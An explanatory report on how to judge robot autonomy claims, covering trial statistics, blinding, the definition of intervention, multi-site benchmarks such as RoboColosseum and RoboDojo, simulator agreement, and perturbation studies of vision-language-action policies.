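A promotional video resembles pass@k because the film crew can make several attempts and show only a good one. A policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10) of producing at least one good take in ten. If a robot succeeds one time in twenty, a crew that films 60 takes has a 95 percent chance of getting a good one. Even a viewer who knows that the crew filmed only once can rule out only success rates below 5 percent.

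A team can select whole tests in the same way, without intending to deceive. A policy with a true success rate of 70 percent has a 15 percent chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten trials. If the team runs five batches of ten and finds a reason to discard each disappointing one, the chance that it gets at least one batch that good to report rises to 55 percent.

Before the first trial, testers should write down how many trials they will run and how they will choose the starting conditions, as Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) advise in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*. They warn against continuing until enough good outcomes appear, because the usual statistics then no longer apply.

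### How to run a fair comparison

Most robot tests are small, so their success rates need confidence intervals, or ranges of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, or 76 percent. The lower bound on its true success rate, at 95 percent confidence, was 64 percent. A buyer who needs 60 percent could accept the robot for those conditions, but one who needs 70 percent could not, even though it succeeded in 76 percent of trials. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded in only 4 of 50 trials.

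Comparing two policies is harder because both results are uncertain. In the pancake test, the top-scoring policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83 percent) and the next best in 11 of 17 (65 percent). Kress-Gazit and colleagues still estimate an 11 percent probability that the second policy is actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, almost no doubt would remain, so a percentage is of little use without the number of trials.

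More trials will not help if the scoring is vague. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two scored the run as a failure and the third as a success. They recommend a detailed written rule, for instance that the cup must end up on the table without tipping over. They say the person who designed the behaviour should write the rule and somebody else should apply it, because a newcomer is more likely to find gaps in it.

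They also recommend blinding, meaning the person who sets up and scores the trials does not know which policy is running. Otherwise, that person might unconsciously lay the shirt a little flatter for the policy they prefer. A test of one robot has no second policy to hide, so it depends even more on a fixed scoring rule and an independent scorer.

Testers should also switch between the policies in random order within a session. After the laboratory was reorganised, one of the shirt-folding policies failed all eight trials from arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. If the team had tested one policy before the reorganisation and its rival afterwards, it could easily have blamed the rival for failures caused by the change in the room.

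The remaining decision is when to stop. With an ordinary statistical test, running 20 trials and adding ten more if the result is unclear is a form of p-hacking, because each extra look increases the risk of finding a "significant" difference by chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that permits repeated looks. The tester first fixes the maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false verdict, such as 5 percent. The method spreads that risk evenly over the possible trials and calculates in advance how large a lead one policy needs at each point. The tester then runs the policies in pairs and stops as soon as the lead is large enough. If the trials run out first, the test gives no verdict, which does not mean that the policies are equal.

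| Task | Success rates of the two policies | Trials per policy before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56 and 92 percent | about 20 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68 and 76 percent | no verdict after 100; about 500 needed |

The second row is more worrying, because robotics papers typically report only 10 to 60 trials per setting, and a new method might well offer an eight-point improvement. The first row also needs some caution, because Snyder and colleagues used five starting positions for the towel, ten times each, and the quick verdict applies only to those positions.

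### The Toyota study

Several of the researchers who proposed these rules work at the Toyota Research Institute, which applied them on an unusually large scale. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks, here about 1,700 hours of them. The team tested whether a two-armed tabletop robot performs better with this broad training than with a policy trained from scratch on one task.

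The team ran 50 real trials of each policy per task in each set of conditions. They grouped the trials into bundles, and in each bundle they ran every policy once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement. The evaluator did not know which policy was running, and restored the scene between trials by matching the camera view to a stored picture. Pairing trials this way can also support rankings of many policies.

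Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each milestone and failure. Other staff then rescored about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 percent of cases, and with 6.3 percent of all answers. Few robotics papers report an estimate of scoring error.

Broad training helped if the team then trained the model further on the task being tested, but results were mixed without that step. In simulation, the team compared the further-trained policy with one trained from scratch. Of 16 familiar tasks, the broadly trained policy was clearly better on three under normal conditions, and on ten when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed. In the real world, the policy trained from scratch failed to set a breakfast table in all 50 trials, so by the rule of three its true success rate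 is probably below 6 percent. The broadly trained policy sometimes succeeded, and made more progress on average even with only 15 percent of the demonstrations for that task.

The success rates themselves are not evidence for an autonomy claim. The team aimed for tasks that the policies would complete about half the time, since differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. It could have raised or lowered the rates by changing the starting positions. People also reset the table after every trial, so the study did not measure how long a robot could work alone.

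Barreiros and colleagues report that, after the tests, they found a programming error that had scaled some of the training data wrongly. They did not repeat the expensive real trials, but a smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had made little difference under normal conditions and had somewhat reduced the broadly trained model's performance when conditions changed. Their intervals also cover chance variation between trials but not between training runs, so the study is stronger evidence that one trained policy beats another than that one training method beats another.

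Even with this much care, Barreiros and colleagues report that 50 trials generally leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that the results in many robotics papers may be noise. In April 2026 the team released its trial-by-trial results as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, which lets outsiders redo the statistics but not the trials themselves.

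### What counts as an intervention

Makers of machines that work all day often report the mean time between interventions, which is the hours of operation divided by the number of interventions. The hours are easy to measure, but the count depends on how "intervention" is defined. Suppose that during an eight-hour shift a remote operator takes control of a robot once, staff answer three requests for advice, and a worker clears 12 jams. The mean time between interventions is eight hours if only the takeover counts, two hours if the requests for advice also count, and 30 minutes if the jams count too.

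| Acts that count as interventions | Number in the shift | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | 1 | 8 hours |
| Taking control and giving advice | 4 | 2 hours |
| Taking control, giving advice and clearing jams | 16 | 30 minutes |

All three figures accurately describe the same shift, so a maker that reports eight hours may have a worse robot than a competitor that reports two. The broadest count is the best evidence of how much human attention the robot needs, but it treats a two-second approval and a 40-minute repair as equal. Minutes of human work per shift would be a useful second figure.

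In driving tests, a safety driver takes over before anyone knows whether the car would have coped. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse these takeovers afterwards to judge what the car would have done. If a company counts only the takeovers it judges necessary, its figure depends on its own simulations and opinions, but if it counts them all, a nervous driver makes the car look worse. Comparing two companies fairly requires the same counting rule, similar roads, and preferably the raw number of takeovers alongside the number judged necessary.

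Once the definition is settled, the rule of three also applies to hours, provided that interventions occur independently and at a steady rate. If a robot works for 100 hours without an intervention, its mean time between interventions is at least 33 hours, with 95 percent confidence.

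## How do robots perform in places they have not seen?

A robot that works for 100 hours without an intervention in one kitchen may fail in another. Success rates and times between interventions describe the places where testers measured them, so a maker who makes a broader claim needs evidence that the robot also works elsewhere. Evidence for a claim about homes in general should come from trials in many homes that supplied no training data, with objects the maker did not choose.

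### From one course to many sites

The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in June 2015, were a famous early test of robots outside the laboratory. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a mock disaster site in Pomona, California, and gave each of 23 teams an hour to get a robot through eight tasks. These included driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. People operated the robots from a distance, but DARPA degraded the communications, with repeated blackouts, so that nobody could steer every movement. Three robots finished all eight tasks, and the winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes. Many robots fell, and only one of those got up without people lifting it.

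Cutting the link between robot and operator is a good way to limit human help without banning it. But the teams knew most of the course in advance, except for one surprise task, and there was only one course. A robot that got through DARPA's door might not have managed one with a different handle.

RoboArena, a testing network that seven academic institutions set up in 2025, tested robots in many ordinary places without remote drivers. According to *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators at each site chose their own tasks and surroundings, then ran two anonymous policies one after the other from the same starting scene. After 612 such comparisons, RoboArena's ranking of the policies was closer to the ranking from exhaustive testing than rankings from conventional tests at one fixed site were. A single site can favour a policy that happens to suit its table or lighting,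 and testing at many sites tends to average out such effects. However, RoboArena used only one type of robot arm, so its results do not show whether the ranking would hold on other robots.

### How RoboColosseum compares policies

RoboColosseum extends this approach to several robots and many more places. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, its operators made 5,699 comparisons, each on a different task, at 124 sites. The sites included offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators because networks that depend on students and volunteers are hard to keep going.

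In each comparison, an operator thinks of a feasible task for the objects available and writes an instruction for it. The server assigns two systems, labelled A and B, without revealing their identities. The operator runs A, restores the scene and runs B, with the same robot, objects, instruction and time limit. The operator then records whether each run succeeded, how far it got, which system did better, and how hard the task seemed on a scale from 1 to 10. If a run threatens to damage something, the operator stops it and counts it as a failure.

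Matching the conditions makes the comparison fair, because both systems face the same difficulties, such as dim lighting in a food court. The success rates themselves are harder to interpret, because they depend on which tasks the operators thought of. Operators who preferred stacking objects would produce different rates from operators who preferred wiping tables.

Five of the eight systems were vision-language-action models trained on recordings from the type of robot they would control. The other three were general AI models not adapted for robots: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. At each step, a general model received the latest camera pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It replied with a target position for the joints, declared the task finished, or gave up. It had at most 30 replies per run, and its declaration of success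 did not count in the scoring.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

If one policy succeeds on half its tasks and another on a third, the first may simply have met easier tasks. RoboColosseum deals with this by using the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing intelligence and attainment tests. The model gives each policy an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, β, on the same scale. The probability that the policy completes the task depends only on the difference between them:

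P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The policy succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 12 percent of the time when its ability is two units lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

The Rasch model uses more of the evidence than a count of wins does. If both policies complete a task, or both fail, a count of wins records a tie. The Rasch model treats two successes as a sign that the task was easy and two failures as a sign that it was hard. It can therefore give a policy more credit for completing a task that the other policy failed.

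Two runs per task give very little evidence about difficulty, so the model also relies on the operators' ratings. It initially assumes that tasks with the same rating are similarly hard and that tasks with higher ratings are harder on average. The results can then shift the estimate for an individual task away from the average for its rating.

Nguyen and colleagues convert the abilities to a scale centred on 1,500, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A policy that completes a task 10 percent of the time has odds of one to nine. A policy rated 400 points higher would have odds of ten to nine on the same task, or about a 53 percent chance of completing it.

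To save time, the server also chooses which systems to compare, favouring the pair for which one more comparison would reduce uncertainty most. This method needed 400 to 500 comparisons to put about 90 percent of pairs in the same order as the full data did, while choosing pairs evenly needed roughly 1,000.

A harder check is whether different places give the same ranking. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On the Franka, a research-grade arm, and the Bimanual-YAM, a two-armed robot, the two rankings matched on the order of about 85 percent of pairs of systems. On the SO-101, a low-cost arm, they matched on only 59 percent, and chance would give 50 percent, so the SO-101 ranking deserves little confidence.

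### Success in unfamiliar places

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth, and no system completed more than 13 percent of its tasks in any of them. Together, the systems succeeded 30.7 percent of the time on tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

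The average share of steps the robots completed fell just as steeply, from 56.6 percent on the easy tasks to 3.5 percent on the hardest.

The steep fall may partly reflect how operators rated the tasks. If they rated them after watching the runs, a task could have seemed harder because both robots had just failed at it. Ratings from someone who had not seen the results would rule this out.

In 901 comparisons between a general model and a specialised policy, the general model made more progress in 394, the specialised policy made more in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of its specialised opponents by 12.1 percentage points of progress and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated ability on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the other two robots, although the ranking for the SO-101 is unstable.

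This is a remarkable result for models given no demonstrations of the task. It suggests that much of what robots lack in a new place is general understanding of scenes and instructions, which these models have, rather than just practice at moving. But the systems they beat were weak. The robot also has to send pictures to a company's server and wait for a reply before each movement, and that delay would be a severe handicap when handling anything that rolls, swings or spills.

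The standard prompt for the general models included a notice that a human operator might send feedback during a run and an instruction to trust it. Such feedback would be an intervention, so anyone citing these runs as evidence of autonomy should check the transcripts for it.

Among the specialised policies, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score in all six categories. Several of the RoboColosseum researchers also developed MolmoAct2, and on two of the robots every specialised policy had been trained on MolmoAct2's datasets. Hiding the policies' names protects the scoring from favouritism, but it doesn't remove any advantage MolmoAct2 had from familiar training data.

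### What 100 demonstrations change

Another RoboColosseum track tests robots in places they have already seen. For each of 20 tasks, five per robot, people steered the robot through the task 100 times at the test site. Each specialised policy then trained on those recordings and attempted the task 25 times, with some variation in the objects' positions.

| Robot | Best policy | Its success rate over five tasks | Success rates of the other four policies |
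|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4 percent | 36.8 to 77.6 percent |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84 percent | 16 to 54.4 percent |
| Bimanual-YAM, two arms | π0.5 | 93.6 percent | 20 to 75.2 percent |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0 percent | 0 percent |

With on-site demonstrations, π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, swept tissues into a dustpan, took a bowl out of a microwave and cleared a table in all 25 trials of each task. These results are far better than those in the open comparisons. They are a reasonable starting point for a business with a few fixed jobs in one building, but the open comparisons are a better guide for a household that wants help with whatever comes up.

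The difference between success rates of about 10 percent and about 90 percent cannot be attributed to the 100 demonstrations alone, because the two tracks used different tasks. Nguyen and colleagues chose the 20 tasks in advance, and some are short, such as closing a laptop or opening a drawer, while operators in the open comparisons could ask for nearly anything. The policies also started from different versions, and those in the open comparisons had broader training on each type of robot. To measure the effect of demonstrations, testers would have to run the same policy on the same tasks at the same site, with and without the demonstrations. Running the trained policy in a different room would then show how much of the improvement carries over.

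The results show that the arms, grippers and cameras are good enough for these tasks, and that a current policy can learn to use them reliably in a familiar place. The same recordings also helped some policies far more than others. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a pen holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 22 trials.

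The progress scores help explain such failures. In a task to close a laptop, the policy G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in every trial, but got it halfway down only once. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials and fully closed in seven. Both policies failed most of the time, but MolmoAct2 needs to improve the very end of the movement, while G0.5 needs to improve nearly all of it.

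Results in unfamiliar places also did not reliably predict which policy would learn best. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was last of the five specialised policies in the open comparisons and first after the demonstrations, while G0.5 fell from second to last. Of the ten possible pairs of policies, three kept their order on the Franka, four on the SO-101 and six on the Bimanual-YAM, which is about what chance would produce. Five policies are too few to prove that performance in unfamiliar places is unrelated to learning ability, but these results give a buyer no good basis for inferring one from the other.

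The humanoid is the clearest evidence that demonstrations are not always enough. It attempted five tasks in real homes in Malaysia, including putting a plate in a rack, folding a towel and hanging up keys. Each of five policies tried each task 25 times, and all 625 attempts failed. By the rule of three, 125 failures per policy put each one's true success rate on this set of tasks below about 2.4 percent. Average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 percent, but all five tasks count walking forward as a step, and in the three tasks with five steps, that step alone earns 20 percent.

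### A human operator as the reference

When a robot fails, its hands may be too clumsy for the task or its policy may be controlling them badly. The humanoid's results suggest that the policy is at fault, because people had steered the same robot through the same tasks to record the demonstrations. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared human and policy control systematically by having expert teleoperators take the same test as the policies.

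The test has 18 real tasks on three types of two-armed robot, including inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and taking apart Lego. Each of ten policies had 100 demonstrations per task and attempted each task ten times. The experts, who each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, completed every task. The best policy, again π0.5, succeeded 12.8 percent of the time, and one policy never succeeded.

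A perfect score by human operators shows that the robot's motors and grippers are not the main limit. The cameras could still be, because an operator standing beside the table could see things that they miss. The experts had also helped record the demonstrations, so they knew the tasks well. An expert's score is the better measure of what the hardware can do, but a first-time operator would be a fairer comparison for a policy in an unfamiliar place.

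RoboDojo tests robots in a fixed setup, not in new places. Its frame holds the robot, cameras and lights in position, and evaluators line up each starting scene with a stored picture. The policies scored low even though this setting closely matched their training.

They also make the 93.6 percent success rate from RoboColosseum look less general. Both tests used a policy called π0.5 with the same number of demonstrations per task, but its success rate differed by a factor of seven. RoboDojo's harder tasks explain much of this difference. There, π0.5 never inserted the charger, but it stacked bowls in six of ten attempts and stood bottles up in five. In RoboColosseum, it stacked bowls in 23 of 25 attempts and stood a bottle up in 20. The robot, the exact objects and the scoring rule therefore made a considerable difference even on similar tasks, though ten attempts leave a wide confidence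 interval.

### Choosing the next condition to test

Testing a policy at many sites shows how often it fails, but not why it fails at a particular site, because the table, the light and the objects all change at once from one room to another. Factor-based testing keeps the room the same and varies a few named conditions separately, but the number of combinations can be large. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, varied an object's position over a grid of 121 squares and used three table heights and three camera positions. This gave 1,089 combinations for a single task, of which the arm could physically attempt 804.

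Liao and colleagues tested every feasible combination of conditions for three tasks, running 2,331 real trials of about a minute each. The results showed which combinations the policy could handle, and the team used them to judge quicker testing methods. The policy had trained with objects in two quarters of the table, at two of the heights and with two of the camera positions, so the trials covered both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

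The quicker method starts by testing 30 randomly chosen combinations. A statistical model uses the scores to predict the result of every untried combination and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The tester next tries the combination that should improve the model most, adds the result and repeats. For example, if the robot always succeeds near the centre of the table, a trial at the edge of a region of failures is much more informative than another trial near the centre.

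With a budget of 100 trials, this approach typically predicted the full map as accurately as random choice did, but with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Liao and colleagues tested the method by replaying it on finished trials, looking up each result instead of running the robot again. They assumed that the policy would behave the same way in a repeated trial. The method would probably save fewer trials if the policy were erratic.

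To estimate the policy's success rate, the tester has to average the model's predictions over all the combinations, weighting each by how often it will occur in use. The share of successes among the trials is not an estimate of that rate, because the method selects conditions where the outcome is uncertain.

In these trials, the object's position affected performance most, the camera's position slightly less and the table height least. But the new camera position was about two and a half feet from the old ones, while the new table height differed by only one inch. A maker who reports that a robot is "robust to table height" should say how many inches the testers changed it by.

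### Simulated copies of real places

All these trials are slow. RoboColosseum needed dozens of staff for six weeks, and a policy has to be tested again after every update. Developers would like to use simulators instead, because a simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, restore a scene exactly and never wear out a gripper.

The simulated place has to resemble a real one closely enough that a policy trained on real pictures behaves normally in it. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a copy from a two-to-five-minute video of the real scene. Software turns the video into many tiny coloured discs in 3D space, which together look like the room from any angle. It also extracts solid surfaces from the discs, so that simulated objects can rest on the table and collide with it. The user scans the robot in the same way and attaches its discs to its joints, so the picture moves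 with the arm. Another program generates the loose objects from photographs. The process takes under an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work.

Slight visual errors in the copies, such as missing shadows, are enough to disturb a policy, so Jain and colleagues briefly train each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes before testing it. Without this training, the simulated results matched the real ones too poorly to rank the policies accurately. The drawback is that the policy tested in simulation is not quite the same as the one that will control the real robot.

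*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies in simulated scenes. People arrange the scenes from a library of about 300 objects, or a language model proposes a scene and the simulator checks that nothing falls over. This takes minutes and gives a wide variety of tasks, but the scenes do not copy particular places, so they cannot show how a robot would do in one customer's kitchen. The policies are trained only on real recordings and tested unchanged. The best, π0.5, completed 28 percent of attempts over 120 tasks. With vaguer instructions in the same scenes, its success rate fell to 15.3 percent.

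X Square Robot, which builds both robots and policies, describes a third approach in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers matched the simulated robots' appearance to that of the real ones and adjusted their movements until the same commands produced the same motion to within millimetres. They collected training demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth and kept the test scenes separate. The best of four policies succeeded 53.9 percent of the time in familiar simulated conditions and 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones.

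RoboDojo's simulated tests show a much larger drop. One leading policy scored 22 points out of 100 in standard scenes and 1.6 when the background, lighting, clutter and objects changed. The size of the drop in unfamiliar surroundings differs between benchmarks and depends on how much the designers let the surroundings vary.

### How well simulated results match real ones

Developers usually measure how well simulated scores match real ones with Pearson's correlation, r. They test several policies in simulation and in the real world, plot each policy's simulated score against its real one, and calculate how close the points come to a straight line. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and an r of 0 means there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order of the policies.

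Jain and colleagues also report how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, they take the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies really score 80, 60 and 55 percent, and the simulator swaps the last two. The errors are 0, 5 and 5 points, and the average is 3.3. Swapping the 80 and the 55 would give a much higher average because their real scores are further apart.

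| Simulator | Compared with | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | Real trials in six matching scenes | Pearson 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| PolaRiS | RoboArena's progress scores | Pearson 0.98 |
| RoboLab | RoboArena's ratings | Spearman 1.00, Pearson 0.68 |
| X2Real | Real robot scores | Pearson-type linear correlation of 0.84 |

These figures are encouraging, particularly the PolaRiS result for individual scenes. In the same study, an older simulated benchmark, LIBERO, was much worse at predicting real-world performance. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 percent on it, although some performed well in the real world and others poorly.

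Even so, the comparisons rest on few policies. RoboLab's perfect ranking covers only four, so a random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching it. The four also differ greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank than policies that are all good. X Square Robot's 0.84 is for one model trained only on real data, so it is not directly comparable with correlations across several policies.

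In RoboDojo, two policies ranked in opposite order in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, X-VLA succeeded 6.5 percent of the time and InternVLA-A1 1.1 percent. On the real robots, X-VLA succeeded 3.3 percent of the time and InternVLA-A1 7.2 percent. Those real-robot rates amount to six and 13 successes in 180 attempts each, so chance may account for some of the reversal. Chen and colleagues also note that they did not design the simulated tasks to match the real ones.

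### Why a correct ranking can hide the true success rate

Jain and colleagues describe a high correlation with few ranking errors as a sign of a well-calibrated simulator, but these measures cannot detect an error that shifts or scales all the scores together. Suppose four policies succeed 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time in real homes, and 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in a simulator. The correlation is a perfect 1.00 and there are no ranking errors, yet every simulated rate is half the real one. A simulator that was too easy could rank the policies just as well and overstate all their success rates.

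The units add to the problem. PolaRiS compares progress scores, not success rates. RoboLab compares its success rates with RoboArena's ratings, which are based on wins and losses and don't measure how often the winner succeeded.

A developer could correct for a constant error by running real trials of a few policies and fitting a line that predicts real scores from simulated ones. However, the line would hold only for similar tasks. PolaRiS and RoboLab both work mainly with rigid objects, because simulators still handle cloth, cables and complicated contact badly. A correction based on mugs and blocks could be very inaccurate for laundry.

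The results for π0.5 make the same point with real numbers.

| Test of π0.5 | Success rate | Its rank among the policies in the test |
|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, Bimanual-YAM, on-site demonstrations | 93.6 percent | First of 5 |
| RoboColosseum, Franka arm, on-site demonstrations | 84 percent | First of 5 |
| RoboLab, 120 simulated tasks | 28 percent | First of 5 |
| RoboDojo, 18 real tasks with demonstrations | 12.8 percent | First of 10 |

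A maker using π0.5 could truthfully advertise the top-ranked policy in any of these four tests, and the buyer would still not know whether it would succeed nine times in ten or once in ten. Simulation is good enough to help a developer choose which of several policies to try in a real kitchen, but the success rate in an autonomy claim has to come from trials in that kitchen or in a fair sample of similar ones.

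## What makes robots fail when conditions change, and can they recover?

Researchers run perturbation studies, which change one condition at a time, to find out why a policy such as π0.5 does well in one test and badly in another. Turning a camera slightly can make a policy fail almost completely, while dimming a room to a tenth of its brightness may barely matter. The outcome also depends on how the robot responds to an error, since a robot that detects a missed grasp and tries again may still finish the task without help.

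### One grasp from camera to contact

A robot picking up a drinking glass from a kitchen counter first needs a usable picture of it. Glare from a window can hide the rim of the glass, but an even loss of light often does little harm. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that when researchers dimmed a room from about 300 lux to 27, a real robot arm's successes fell from 49 to 46 out of 50 trials. All three extra failures came in one task, sweeping a cylinder.

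The policy may not be the only reason a robot keeps working when the light changes. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a similar test with four policies on a low-cost arm. The researchers cut the room light 11.5-fold, but the cameras compensated, so the pictures were barely darker. The test is fair evidence of how the whole robot performs in a dim room, but not of how the policy handles dark pictures. Testers who want to evaluate the policy itself should save the camera pictures as well as measure the light.

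The robot also has to work out how far away the glass is. Many robots use a depth camera, which typically sends out infrared light and calculates distances from the light that returns. Clear glass lets most of the infrared through, so the camera may measure the distance to the counter behind it or get no reading. A polished pan can reflect the light and seem farther away than it is. The gripper may then reach for a point where there is nothing to hold. A policy that uses only colour images avoids false depth readings, but it has to judge distance from appearance, and a transparent object offers few visual clues.

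A knock to the camera can cause a larger error. The policy learns which arm movement goes with an object at each place in the picture. If the camera turns by 2 degrees, an object one metre away seems to move by 3.5 centimetres, and a turn of 10 degrees shifts it by about 18 centimetres. The picture alone may not allow the policy to distinguish a moved object from a moved camera. When the researchers who had dimmed the room instead rotated the camera view by about 13 degrees, the arm succeeded in only 11 of 50 trials. It still swept the cylinder in eight of ten trials but never pressed the button or put an object in its place.

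A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the arm and sees the object from close up. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) blacked out the outside camera's picture in a simulator. Three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded between 43 and 67 percent of the time, but they almost always failed when both pictures were black. The wrist camera is also a weak point. In simulated tests by Yang and colleagues, policies worked fairly well with a displaced outside camera, but often failed unless the wrist camera stayed very close to its normal position.

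Next, the robot has to find the right object among the others on the counter. In a real-robot test in *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 moved a cucumber in nine of ten trials on a clear table and in four of ten with other objects nearby. It handed over a flower in nine of ten trials under normal conditions, three of ten with extra objects and two of ten after the researchers covered the table with a checkered cloth. Even with only ten trials per condition, a fall from nine successes to two is very unlikely to be chance.

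The arm then has to move on up-to-date information. If an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second acts on a picture taken 0.2 seconds earlier, its hand is four centimetres from where the picture shows it. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 disturbances, one at a time, to seven policies in a simulator. With delayed commands, the policies kept an average of 48 percent of their normal success rate. Losing some commands did less harm, leaving 70 percent, perhaps because a late command can be wrong for the arm's new position. False readings of the gripper's position did more harm than either, leaving 39 percent, even though the camera pictures were unchanged.

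Finally, the fingers touch the glass, and they can lift it only if there is enough friction. If each of two fingers presses with force N, and the coefficient of friction is μ, the grip can hold a weight W only if 2μN ≥ W. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 when the glass is dry, each finger needs to press with 2.9 newtons, but if μ falls to 0.2 when it is wet, each needs 7.4. This difference is hard to see with a camera, and pressing hard every time would crush a paper cup. Cloth changes shape as soon as the fingers touch it, so its position in the last picture is already out of date. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists friction and soft materials among the details that can make a skill learned in simulation fail.

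### Learning the place instead of the object

Many perturbation studies start from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, which has 40 tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions shift by amounts too small to see. A policy can therefore score over 90 percent by memorizing where everything is.

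This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but is not the reason the answer is right. If the salad dressing is in the same spot in every training recording, "go to that spot" and "find the salad dressing" fit the recordings equally well, and only testing the robot with the bottle moved can show which rule it learned.

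Zhou and colleagues tested three robot policies after changing the objects' positions in one group of tasks. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. The arm also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

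The empty grasp is slightly weaker evidence against the policy, because nobody had trained it to refuse impossible requests. The moved bottle is a fairer test, since that task was still possible. The robot could also put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies with seven kinds of change, and most did worst when the outside camera moved or the arm started in a different pose. One policy, π0, had a success rate of 94.2 percent before the changes. This fell to 15.8 percent with a moved camera and 6.6 percent with a new starting pose, but only to about 79 percent with new lighting or backgrounds. Liao and colleagues describe the same general pattern in earlier benchmarks. Some of the camera changes were large, with the camera up to twice as far away or swung around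 the scene by as much as 75 degrees, so the camera results don't measure the effect of a small bump.

Changing the wording of the instructions hurt performance comparatively little, but one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, coped largely by ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the policy tended to go for the original object. Tests of whether a robot follows instructions should therefore include pairs of trials in which the scene is identical and only the request differs.

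Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If two changes each leave a policy with 80 percent of its normal success rate and act independently, both together should leave 64 percent. The pairs consistently reduced success more than this kind of calculation predicts. Since a new home changes many conditions at once, testing one change at a time will tend to make a robot look more robust than it is.

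### Do newer policies hold up better?

Some newer policies do much better on the same disturbances. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer systems on the 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. The table compares two of them with π0, which Fei and colleagues had tested on the same tasks.

| What changed | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 percent | 96.5 percent | 97.9 percent |
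| Outside camera's view | 13.8 percent | 70.6 percent | 64.4 percent |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 percent | 75.1 percent | 38.4 percent |
| Object layout | 68.9 percent | 86.5 percent | 74.9 percent |
| Image noise | 79.0 percent | 87.1 percent | 84.4 percent |
| Lighting | 85.0 percent | 96.8 percent | 94.9 percent |
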